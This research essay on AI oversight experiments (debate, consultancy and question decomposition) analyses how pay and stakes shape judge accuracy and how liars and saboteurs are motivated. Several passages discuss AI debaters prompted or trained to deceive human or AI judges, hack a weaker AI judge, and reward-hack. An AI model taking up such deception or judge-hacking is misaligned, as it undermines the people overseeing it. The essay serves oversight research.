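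During training, Khan and colleagues also showed judges a score based on another proper rule, the *quadratic score*. In its usual form, the penalty is the square of the probability the judge gave to the false answer. Many judges thought they would score best by always giving the most confident answer possible. The mistake is understandable, because this rule penalizes exaggeration only slightly. A judge who is 80% sure expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%, while under the logarithmic score the penalty for reporting 100% and being wrong is infinite. Khan and colleagues removed the score and had judges play a training game about confidence instead. In induced-value theory's terms, the score was not salient, because judges misunderstood how it depended on their reports. Paying judges by their score would have discouraged exaggeration only after someone had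 explained the rule to them.

These judges earned a flat wage and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% in other sessions where they saw no arguments. Selected, well-paid readers can evidently judge carefully without a bonus for accuracy. Judges who questioned the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. The pay rate it gives, about $16 an hour, is for a screening survey, so we can infer little from it about what judges gained from a correct verdict. The researchers controlled the quality of judging in other ways, by requiring written comments in every round and discarding unusually short sessions.

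The researchers also selected judges differently for the two protocols. Sixty-eight people judged consultancies, and 51 of them were then chosen to judge debates, with preference given to those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Final accuracy was 70.1% in debates and 60.0% in consultancies. Accuracy before the sessions was similar (63.2% and 61.4%), so the debate judges did not start out knowing much more. But thoughtful readers may learn more from any transcript, and these judges had also practised on consultancies. Part of the ten-point advantage may therefore come from the judges rather than from debate. A fairer comparison would use the same 51 people's results in both protocols.

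Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through the research platform Prolific and kept 507. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others to balance the groups. They report hourly pay for each condition and say that some participants received extra bonuses, but do not say that any payment depended on correct verdicts. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for judges of ordinary debates and £11.48 for judges of consultancies. If everyone received a fixed fee per session, as is usual on Prolific, the higher rate could mean either that debate judges received more or that they finished sooner. Consultancy judges had to write questions, which takes time.

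Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 of the 507 judges; the others took part in consultancies or in different versions of debate. Of the 92, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. When accuracy starts below 50%, it will move towards 50% even if judges answer at random the second time, so careless answers could look like a small benefit from debate. But if the 23 who switched had done so regardless of the truth, about 10 of them would have abandoned a right answer, rather than 4. Judges therefore seem to have learned something from the debates, although 57.6% is not far above guessing. Among the 80 consultancy judges, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

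| Experiment | Judges' basic pay | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly wage | Higher place on a leaderboard |
| Parrish and colleagues, 90-second limit | $0.15 per judgement | $0.40 |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Freelance work | Up to $0.60, with deductions for wrong verdicts |
| Khan and colleagues | $35 an hour | None |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | About $16 an hour for the screening survey | Not stated with that rate |
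| Carro and colleagues | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour on average, depending on the condition | None described |

Judges without a cash bonus for being right had the highest accuracy in these experiments. This is weak evidence against bonuses, because the judges who earned them could search the story and had strict time limits, while researchers who paid no bonus heavily selected or trained their judges. General research on pay suggests that a bonus would make judges read for longer and modestly improve their verdicts. It would probably help most with arguments that judges would otherwise miss, and least when a dishonest consultant has hidden the decisive passage.

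### Prompted and trained debaters

When AI models do the arguing, researchers don't have to ask whether a participant is bored or wants more money, but they still have to find out whether the model argues for a false answer as well as it could. A prompt that assigns a false answer is much like a role instruction given to a person. The consultant's prompt in the COVID-19 experiment even included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

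Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a false answer, even when the prompt told them not to. The researchers attribute this to earlier training that favoured honest answers. Models conceded less when they were reminded of their assigned answer, and when the questions had a plausible false answer and plenty of text to quote from. Changing the prompt did not prevent concessions on general-knowledge and maths questions, where a persuasive false case is harder to build.

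Khan and colleagues also tried giving the dishonest debater its own prompt with advice on deception. Judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought the protocol had improved. Khan and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same prompt and chose prompts by how often a debater beat other debaters, counting debates in which it defended the true answer and those in which it defended the false one. A debater that gives up on false answers wins less often, even though judge accuracy can rise. Researchers could compare human debaters the same way, by having each argue both true and false answers against a range of opponents.

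Selecting speeches for persuasiveness adds some of the pressure to persuade that a prompt lacks. For the main tests with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second instance of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one it found most persuasive. In experiments with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selection improved debaters' arguments more when they defended the true answer, and consultants' arguments more when they defended a false one.

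Picking the best of 16 speeches can't produce a strategy that the model never tries. The selecting model also compared each speech with a placeholder reply that said only that the opponent's answer was best. This favours speeches that sound convincing on their own but might not survive a good reply. Khan and colleagues doubt whether their results would hold for models without a tendency to be honest.

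Training on wins comes closer to a payoff, because the outcome of each debate changes how the debater argues later. It is still not quite like a human bonus, because a person who understands the bonus can try harder immediately, while a model changes only over many debates. Training can also weaken the model's habit of conceding, just as a large enough bonus might overcome a person's reluctance to lie.

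Carro and colleagues summarise three results from training models to debate. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models through self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself, and judges became more accurate. In a 2026 project by Wells and colleagues, debaters learned to hack a weaker AI judge, and accuracy on mathematical problems also rose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found less reward hacking than in ordinary training with AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

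Training debaters to win can therefore make debate more informative while also teaching them to exploit the judge. Prompted debaters may show neither effect, so experiments with them could underestimate both the benefits of debate and its dangers. Results with AI judges also may not apply to people. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with very different ratings from AI judges, and human judges were about equally accurate with both. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, so the tricks a debater learns for fooling an AI judge may not work on people.

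If a debater's training reward comes from human verdicts, the judges' incentives affect what it learns. Suppose many judges decide after the opening statements because they gain nothing by reading on. Training would favour debaters that open with their most misleading quotation, even if an opponent could easily answer it in the next round. Paying those judges to wait for the reply would make their verdicts more accurate, and the debater would stop winning with quotations that a reply can refute.

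## Experiments that split a task among many people

A debate usually has one judge, so researchers know whose careful work they are paying for. When dozens of people each handle a small piece of a question, researchers can see whether the final answer is right, but they often can't tell whose work made it right.

The hypothesis behind decomposition is that people can keep splitting a hard question until each part is *self-contained*, meaning that someone can answer it without knowing the whole question. Engineers at a car company also divide their work, but they know they are building a car. If the hypothesis holds, people could supervise an AI system's work on problems that none of them understands as a whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists decomposition as a way to supervise tasks for which better-trained human judges are unlikely to be enough.

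### Question trees and relays

In late 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten volunteers from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A participant saw one small piece of work at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer it or write sub-questions for others, so each SAT question became a tree of sub-questions. Participants could do anything the software allowed.

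The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but a group needed at least one or two hours, which was longer than the session. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and the researchers came to prefer limits on how much each person could read and write.

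In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe another Ought experiment, a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before handing over to someone new. In 48 hours of work on 40 problems, the players solved four.

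A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Problems in the relay received 72 minutes on average, so one person might have spent at least as long on many of them. Players also used much of that time to catch up on earlier work. One recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. The longest chain had 41 players and almost seven hours of work. It probably failed because of a one-line bug that stayed in the code until the end.

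Relay players helped the group most when they made a small contribution and tidied the notes for the next person, rather than trying to get as far as possible themselves. According to Ought, people tended to need several turns to learn this. A prize for whoever entered the right answer would have encouraged players to push for the answer on their own turn instead.

### Adding a malicious expert

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge must decide what a critic thought of a music album but may read no more than 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review. One gives an honest answer, and the other tries to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong one, though neither can misquote the review. The judge may ask up to six questions. The two experts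 also answer each question, and a different judge decides between their answers in the same way. This repeats until a judge can decide without asking anything.

Ought advertised for contractors to play all three roles at $25 an hour, and there is no sign of a bonus for malicious experts who won. Participants found tactics that suited only this game and these reviews, although the researchers had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full time, and that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. One game ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching a verdict.

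To make games finish, the researchers had the two experts agree to explore a single branch of the tree and yield to each other on the rest. A malicious expert with money at stake would have a reason to insist on the branch where the honest expert was weakest. The contractors don't seem to have been that ruthless. Ought thanked them for hiding jokes in their malicious answers, which suggests that they enjoyed the role and cared about more than winning, since a joke could expose the lie.

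### Arguments judged one step at a time

The film-review experiment, in which each judge saw a single step of an argument, was simpler and produced clearer numbers. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, at least four for each step. Judges saw a bare claim, the claim with quotations for and against it, or one step of a full tree of sub-claims and quotations. Full trees averaged about four steps.

The researchers turned these judgements into a verdict by setting how high an estimate a step needed and which judge's estimate to count, from the most sceptical to the median. They chose both settings after seeing the data, separately for each version, so that more than 80% of accepted claims were true.

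| What judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Steps of a full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the argument into more steps did not clearly help, and the results depended heavily on the settings. When a claim passed only if roughly three-quarters of the judges put every step above 50%, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed.

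The settings in the last row of the table also made the result sensitive to careless judges. A tree received about 32 judgements, and in effect a single estimate below about 23% was enough to reject it. If three of the 32 came from people who picked a number at random, there would be a 54% chance (1 − 0.77³) that they would cause a true claim to be rejected. Judges who carelessly rated every step as likely would do less harm under this rule, as long as a careful judge also looked at each step.

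Most of the false claims that passed under the looser rule passed because judges did not notice that something was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the critic was excited to see it spread. In fact, the critic was glad that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations.

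The false arguments came from Ought's own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment. Ought acknowledges that this may have biased them, and that untrained experts may be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. The employees also chose which false claims to defend, so they could help the method succeed by picking claims that were easy to refute, or try to fool the judges by picking claims that were almost true. On review, three of the nine false claims that passed were not clearly false.

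After January 2020, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on a larger scale.

### Recent studies with an AI doing the splitting

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine subtasks. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, sent the other 20% to people, and then combined all the answers. Fifty-nine online workers, paid £15 an hour, had about an hour for up to 17 questions. Xu and colleagues chose all the questions because the model was unsure of the answers.

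This method answered 26.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the model alone and 28.4% for people who answered whole questions without the model's help. The effect of splitting varied widely by question type. It helped with questions that needed separate facts from a web search and with questions about long texts. It hurt on graduate-level science questions, and it never gave a correct answer on 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

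Xu and colleagues explain that the model split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question it was asked about the conversation. When an assistant gave gardening advice, for example, the workers received subtasks about gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the assistant had a hidden aim. Even the successful results provide little evidence of how carefully people worked. On the questions about long texts, the model sent only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so most of the gain probably came from how the model organised its own work.

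In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people made decisions with AI advice, and some followed a workflow of smaller steps. The study is about working step by step, not dividing a task among strangers. Neither experiment included a saboteur.

### Why a shared bonus motivates nobody

Suppose 20 workers each handle one step of a question and split a $10 bonus equally if the final answer is right. If one worker's extra care raises the chance of success by two percentage points, the group's expected bonus rises by 20 cents ($10 × 0.02), but that worker's share of the increase is only one cent.

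If a worker values the effort of taking care at three cents, it isn't worthwhile, because it raises that worker's expected pay by only one cent. Yet if all 20 workers took care and the improvements added up, the chance of success would rise by 40 points and each worker would earn another 20 cents on average. Even then, a worker who slacked off would save three cents' worth of effort and lose only one cent in expected pay. In the earlier model of effort, the bonus increased a debater's incentive to work harder by B·p′(e). When n people share the bonus, it increases each person's incentive by only B·p′(e)/n.

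Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if pay can depend only on a team's joint result, no way of dividing all of that result among the members gives every member enough reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. An outsider who can withhold or add money, such as a researcher, can do better. If the researcher promised every worker the full $10, each would gain 20 cents from taking care, but a single correct answer would cost $200.

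Paying for individual steps is cheaper. Suppose the same care makes a worker's own step 10 percentage points more likely to be right, and one error in five spoils the final answer. Care then makes the final answer two points more likely to be right, as in the example. Paying 50 cents for each correct step costs at most $10 per question and makes care worth five cents to the worker. The researcher could also check a random tenth of the steps and pay $5 for each one that is right. This requires a tenth of the checking but keeps the average cost and the incentive the same (0.1 × 0.1 × $5 = 5 cents).

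| Payment | Worker's gain from extra care | How a worker can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per completed subtask | Nothing | Rush, or create more subtasks than the question needs |
| Equal share of $10 for the final answer | 1 cent | Leave the careful work to others, or pass on forbidden hints |
| 50 cents per correct subtask | 5 cents | Avoid hard subtasks |
| $5 if a spot check finds the subtask correct | 5 cents | Take care only over work that looks easy to check |

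Every payment for a correct step requires someone to know the right answer to that step. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment, but decomposition is meant for problems where nobody has the answers in advance. Researchers could instead pay people for agreeing with others who judged the same step, but that rewards guessing what others will say. In the film-review experiment, average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims, so a judge paid for agreement would often have earned more by accepting a false claim.

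Dataset builders commonly pay by the piece and check the work afterwards. *MoNaCo* (2025) describes 24 online workers who earned $0.90 for each complex question they wrote and broke down into steps. After others had answered the steps and validated the work, 1,315 of the 1,851 questions remained. The checks protected the dataset, but because the price was fixed, workers had no financial reason to improve an acceptable breakdown.

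A bonus for the final answer also encourages people to break the isolation that the experiment is supposed to test, because anyone who wants the group to succeed has a reason to slip extra context into an answer. In the film-review experiment, the researchers asked judges whether they had already seen other parts of the argument, and discarded the judgements of those who said they had. Judges whose pay depended on the result might have denied it.

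### What a saboteur has to achieve

Researchers can plant a saboteur to test whether the method still works with one bad participant. The saboteur's wrong answer has to look right to whoever sees that step, and it has to change the final result. If several people work on the same step, the wrong answer also has to outweigh theirs.

A half-hearted saboteur may make errors so obvious that they get caught or so trivial that they do no damage, and either makes decomposition look robust. As an invented example, suppose such a saboteur's errors slip through 30% of the time and, when they do, spoil the final answer 20% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 6% of cases. A determined saboteur looks for the step on which everything depends and words the answer carefully. If those errors slip through 50% of the time and then spoil the final answer 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 40% of cases.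 An experimenter who tested only the half-hearted saboteur could report that the method withstands 94% of attacks, when it withstands only 60% of attacks by a determined one.

The saboteur's instructions matter too. Someone told to answer one step wrongly can comply with a harmless mistake, but making the *final* answer wrong requires working out how the step will be used. This may be impossible in a system that hides the whole question from everyone, in which case the isolation offers some protection. But an AI system that contributes to many steps could infer the question from them, and the malicious expert in Ought's album game knew the question from the start. An experiment in which the saboteur sees only one isolated step therefore tests a weaker attack.

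Researchers can create a financial incentive for sabotage more easily than for honest work. A lone saboteur who earns $10 for a wrong final answer keeps all of it, so raising the chance of failure by 20 percentage points increases the saboteur's expected earnings by $2. An honest worker in the same experiment gains one cent from extra care. If researchers paid both sides only for the final answer, a motivated saboteur would face 19 people with almost no reason to pay attention, and decomposition would look more fragile than it is.

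The bug in the 41-person relay was probably a mistake, and it survived even though every later player was free to correct it. A capable saboteur could have hidden an error at least as well. But the relay had no separate checkers, so it doesn't show whether such an error would survive if several people judged each step.

### What a failure can mean

A group of hourly workers or volunteers may fail to solve a problem in pieces because the problem doesn't divide well, or because the participants were careless, lacked the ability to solve their parts, or had too little practice at working this way. Goldhaber, who ran the relay, later wrote in a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

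Lack of motivation is not the most obvious explanation for Ought's early results. The volunteers came from organisations with an interest in the idea, and a limit of 90 seconds or ten minutes left little room to try harder. Herbst estimates from an experiment with randomised wage offers that hourly contracts lower workers' productivity by about 6%. An effect of that size would not explain 36 unsolved problems out of 40. But small lapses can accumulate when every step has to be right. If an answer depends on 20 steps, it is right 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, but only 54% of the time when each is 97% reliable. Slack work that is hard to notice in any one step could therefore be mistaken for a failure of the whole method.

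The evidence for problems with skill and practice is better. Not every relay player could have solved the problems alone, and most players worked on only a few of them. The relay had no comparison that could separate lack of skill from the effect of splitting the task. Researchers would need to give the same people comparable problems to solve alone, with the same pay and total time. If they succeeded alone but failed as a group, that would suggest that splitting the task caused the failure, or at least splitting by people who hadn't learned how to do it.

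Some failures do point to the method, or at least to the version that researchers tested. A bonus could not have helped the expert who saw the gap in the argument about the Chinese ban, because the rules allowed only quotations in reply. Xu and colleagues' result on suspicious assistants is also hard to blame on lazy workers, because the questions had yes-or-no answers and even people who guessed should have been right about half the time. A score of zero means that the question got lost when the model divided up the task.

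In less clear-cut cases, researchers could raise the pay for each correct step and measure the accuracy of the steps and the final answer separately. If both improve, the earlier failure was partly due to a lack of effort. If only the steps improve, the researchers should look at how they divided the question and combined the answers.

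## How stakes can change a comparison between protocols

Better-motivated liars would probably lower judge accuracy in many oversight experiments. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which protocol is better. If paying liars a bonus made judges five points less accurate in both debates and consultancies, debate would keep the same lead. The comparison would change only if the bonus affected accuracy more in one protocol than in the other.

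In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, the economist Jack Fitzgerald distinguishes between measuring a level and measuring the effect of a treatment. How much people will pay for a food product is a level, and how much more they will pay if it carries a sustainability label is an effect. Hypothetical stakes distort a level if they change the average answer, but they distort an effect only if the treatment works differently when nothing is at stake. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges' 84% accuracy in debates is a level, and debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is an effect.

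### How averages can match while effects differ

Let Y be the outcome, such as whether the judge was right. D is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and S is 1 when stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. Apart from random variation, Fitzgerald's model is:

Y = a + b1·D + b2·S + b3·(D × S)

| | Real stakes | Hypothetical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the treatment | a | a + b2 |
| With the treatment | a + b1 | a + b1 + b2 + b3 |
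| Effect of the treatment | b1 | b1 + b3 |

A researcher who uses hypothetical stakes measures b1 + b3 but wants to know b1, so the bias is b3, as the last row shows. Fitzgerald calls it *interactive hypothetical bias*.

Most experiments on hypothetical stakes compare average outcomes with and without real stakes but have no treatment, so they cannot estimate b3. If a share m of participants received a treatment, that comparison would give b2 + m·b3, which is zero whenever b2 equals −m·b3, however large b3 is.

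Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates when there is no bonus. A bonus makes consultants better at deceiving, and accuracy in consultancies falls to 70%. In debates it mostly helps the honest side, and accuracy rises to 88%. The bonus therefore widens debate's lead from 10 points to 18. But with equal numbers of consultancies and debates, average accuracy is 79% with or without the bonus, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the bonus makes no difference.

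Fitzgerald's *Money Talks* gives the example of a 2005 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury on whether people avoid risk more when larger sums are involved. Average choices did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical stakes, but the effect of larger sums on risk avoidance did.

Researchers often overlook this. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited at least one of two studies that found no difference in average patience or risk-taking. Fifteen of those articles did so to justify using data from purely hypothetical experiments.

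### Three re-analyses

Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else. In the first, by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided five euros between two envelopes, their own and a stranger's. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give, or in the stranger's, so they had to take. In the second, by Fang and colleagues, people chose whether to buy a strawberry yogurt, and some did so in a virtual-reality supermarket. The third was one of the tasks Enke and colleagues gave students in Nairobi. In this task, an irrelevant number, the anchor, could bias the students' estimates. Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper gives the figures, with standard errors in brackets.

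| Experiment | Change in the average outcome under hypothetical stakes | Change in the treatment's effect under hypothetical stakes (b3) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing five euros | +9.3 percentage points given away (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
| Buying yogurt | +18.2 percentage points more purchases (4.0) | +4.9 points (8.0) |
| Estimates from 0 to 100 | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 points for each point of the anchor (0.07) |

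In the first experiment, hypothetical stakes made people more generous on average but reduced the effect of starting with the money in their own envelope. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that this effect would increase along with average generosity.

None of the three estimates of b3 is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −20 to just above zero, and for the yogurt experiment from about −11 to +21. In the third comparison, b3 is 99.7% smaller than the change in the average, but partly because the units differ. The change in the average is for a switch from real to hypothetical stakes, while b3 is for a one-point change in a hundred-point anchor. Fitzgerald also found few suitable experiments with public data, and knew of the third because one of its authors had taught him. The re-analyses therefore can't show how often hypothetical stakes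 mislead. The algebra is the stronger part of his argument, since it shows that a study of averages can't rule the problem out.

In a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald cites, a donation-based incentive made people less likely to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do so. A researcher who had asked only about intentions would have advised against an incentive that worked.

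### Debate's lead when liars earn money

In an oversight experiment, let D stand for using debate instead of consultancy, and S for arguing without a bonus for winning. Michael and colleagues gave their participants instructions and leaderboards but no bonus, so both of their results, 84% judge accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, were measured under S, without real stakes.

Suppose a bonus would lower judge accuracy by c points when the consultant is dishonest and by d points in debates, and would not change results with honest consultants. Only half of the consultants are dishonest, so accuracy in consultancies would fall by c/2. Debate's lead would then be:

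(84 − d) − (74 − c/2) = 10 + c/2 − d

The lead changes by c/2 − d. In Fitzgerald's model, b3 is the same quantity with the opposite sign, because he measures the change from real stakes to hypothetical ones.

Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time without a bonus. If c is 15, they would do so 55% of the time with one. The table shows debate's lead for several values of d.

| Fall in debates (d) | Accuracy in debates | Accuracy in consultancies | Debate's lead |
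|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 79% | 66.5% | 12.5 points |
| 7.5 points | 76.5% | 66.5% | 10 points |
| 10 points | 74% | 66.5% | 7.5 points |
| 15 points | 69% | 66.5% | 2.5 points |
| 17.5 points | 66.5% | 66.5% | None |

Because every debate has a dishonest side but only half of consultancies do, a bonus that helped liars equally in both protocols would lower accuracy twice as much in debate, and most of debate's lead would disappear. Debate keeps its full lead only if the honest debater cancels at least half of the bonus's benefit to the liar.

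There is some reason to think an opponent can do this, since Khan and colleagues' more persuasive AI debaters made AI judges more accurate. But those debaters became more persuasive on both sides, and a bonus might not help both sides equally.

Fitzgerald has also proposed an experiment in which participants report a business's earnings and can keep money by underreporting. In one version, each report has a 5% chance of being audited, and anyone caught earns nothing for that report. He predicts that the threat of an audit will matter less when the money is hypothetical, since people then have nothing to lose. A debate opponent acts somewhat like an auditor, so unpaid debates might also understate how much an opponent restrains a liar. The parallel is imperfect because an embezzler can decide to report honestly, while a debater assigned a false answer can only choose a safer way to defend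 it.

### When pay helps the honest side too

A bonus would also give honest debaters a reason to search harder. If that raised accuracy in debates by g points, debate's lead would change by c/2 − d + g. With c at 15 and d at 10, the lead would shrink by 2.5 points if g were 0 and grow by 1.5 points if g were 4.

The causes that Michael and colleagues gave for wrong verdicts set a rough upper limit on g. They attributed the wrong verdict in about 11 of the 154 debates to an honest debater's failure to present important evidence. If a bonus had prevented all of these failures, and judges had then decided correctly every time, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. A bonus would be unlikely to achieve that, since some debaters probably saw the relevant passage and misjudged its importance.

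Honest consultants could improve too. They failed to present important evidence in about 5 of the 96 consultancies, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 5 points for consultancy. Most of the benefit to honest speakers would then cancel out. With c at 15, d at 10 and both ceilings reached, debate's lead would be about 9.5 points, close to the original 10.

The result also depends on how often consultants have to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse can artificially weaken consultancy. It favors *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If a share f of consultants were dishonest, debate's lead would change by f·c − d. When f is small, more persuasive liars hardly affect consultancy, so almost any damage to debate reduces its lead.

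Debate might have no lead over consultancy if few consultants were dishonest. Judges in consultancies were 74% accurate overall and 60% accurate when the consultant was dishonest. Since consultants were evenly split between honest and dishonest, judges were about 88% accurate when the consultant was honest. If only a tenth of consultants were dishonest and judges behaved as before, accuracy in consultancies would be about 85%, slightly better than in debates. The even split is reasonable for a worst case, but a researcher who wants to know how debate compares with a usually honest adviser should not use the ten-point lead, with or without a correction for stakes.

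### The missing experiment

No published oversight experiment has varied both the protocol and the stakes, so c and d are guesses. To estimate them, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups run at the same time: debate and consultancy, each with and without a bonus for winning. Comparing a paid study with an unpaid one wouldn't be enough. Fitzgerald gives the example of economists who pay economics students and psychologists who don't pay psychology students. If their results differ, nobody can tell whether the money or the choice of students was responsible.

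Honest and dishonest speakers should earn the same bonus. If only dishonest speakers could earn one, the experiment would measure the effect of motivating one side, and debate would look weaker than it would against an AI system whose training rewards both sides for winning. The groups without a bonus should get the same expected amount as a flat payment, because Drobner and colleagues found that a higher fixed fee also raises effort. One of the two debaters wins each time, so with a $10 bonus, the equivalent flat payment would be $5 each. Consultants convinced their judges about 64% of the time in the 2023 experiment, so their flat payment would be about $6.40.

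Judges should receive the same pay in all four groups and should not know which group they are in. A judge who learns that an adviser earns $10 for a successful lie may distrust everything the adviser says, and the bonus would then appear to make liars less convincing. Researchers can avoid this without deceiving judges by telling every judge that the adviser may or may not earn a bonus for persuading them.

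Judge accuracy alone would not explain a result, so researchers should also record how long each speaker prepares. Raters who don't know about the bonus could score how convincing each argument is for its assigned answer, as the raters in Parrish and colleagues' follow-up did. If paid liars' arguments score higher but accuracy in debates stays the same, the honest speakers' arguments have probably improved too, and their ratings would show whether they did.

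Participants should also practise, with feedback on which arguments worked. The researcher has to decide whether the bonus applies during practice. If the bonus starts after practice, the experiment measures how much harder people try with the skills they already have. If it applies from the first session, the experiment also measures what they learn because they want the money. The second design is closer to how an AI system is trained, but it takes longer and makes it harder to separate the effect of effort from the effect of learning.

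Some people will refuse to defend a false answer, and more may refuse when there is no bonus. The group without a bonus would then contain fewer people who are reluctant to lie, which would hide part of the bonus's effect. Researchers can largely avoid this by asking people whether they will accept either role before assigning them to a group.

### How many sessions it would take

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a true effect of a given size four times out of five. For a difference between two percentages, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

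n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, and p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies. With 84% and 74%, the sum in square brackets is about 0.327 and the squared difference is 0.01, so each group needs roughly 256 sessions. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gives slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference.

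Detecting a *change* in the difference takes many more sessions, because the estimate combines four percentages instead of two, and each has its own random error. If the four groups vary about as much as before, detecting a ten-point change takes roughly 512 sessions in each group, or 2,048 in total.

| What the experiment should detect | Sessions per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Debate leads consultancy by 10 points | 256 | 512 |
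| Pay changes that lead by 10 points | 512 | 2,048 |
| Pay changes that lead by 5 points | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Pay changes that lead by 2.5 points | 8,192 | 32,768 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this pattern in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as b3. In a balanced experiment, its standard error is twice that of the average effect, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the sample. An interaction half as large, which Gelman considers a sensible starting assumption, needs sixteen times the sample, the same ratio as between the table's third and first rows. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, if a second factor cuts an effect by 70%, a study with 100 people in two groups has to grow to 800 people in four.

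The changes in the worked examples, 2.5 points in either direction, are therefore far too small to measure this way. The 2023 experiment had 250 sessions with human debaters. Including those with AI debaters, it collected 413 in about seven months, and at that pace 2,048 sessions would take nearly three years. Carro and colleagues had 507 human judges in five experiments, and used AI debaters, which don't have to read a story or be paid.

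These totals also assume that sessions are independent. Repeated sessions with the same few debaters provide less information than the same number of sessions with different debaters. If results from the same debater have a correlation of 0.05 and each debater takes part in 20 sessions, the required number of sessions almost doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). Researchers should therefore recruit more debaters rather than give a few debaters more sessions.

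Running the four groups with too few sessions could be worse than not running them. With 512 sessions in total and a true change of 5 points, the experiment would have about a 10% chance of finding a significant result. Gelman's simulation shows that significant results in such a case exaggerate the effect more than threefold on average. A researcher who got a significant result would typically report that pay changes debate's lead by about 17 points.

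An insignificant result would not show that pay is harmless. Reporting the range of changes consistent with the data would be more useful. With 2,048 sessions, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate were close to zero, researchers could conclude that a bonus of the size tested would not eliminate a ten-point lead, though it might still shrink the lead considerably.

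### Cheaper tests

Correcting old results requires the four-group experiment. A researcher who only wants to know whether debate beats consultancy against motivated liars can leave out the groups without a bonus. About 512 sessions would then be enough if debate's lead stayed at ten points, and about 1,160 if it fell to 7.5, as in the earlier table. This follows Fitzgerald's general advice to use real stakes rather than try to prove them unnecessary.

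Researchers could also measure c by itself. If a bonus raised dishonest consultants' success from 40% to 55%, about 170 dishonest sessions with the bonus and 170 without would be enough to detect the difference. Keeping the judges' starting odds even would require as many honest sessions, for a total of about 680. A large c would be a clear reason to distrust results from unpaid liars. A small c would be only partly reassuring, because a bonus might still help a liar who has to answer an opponent.

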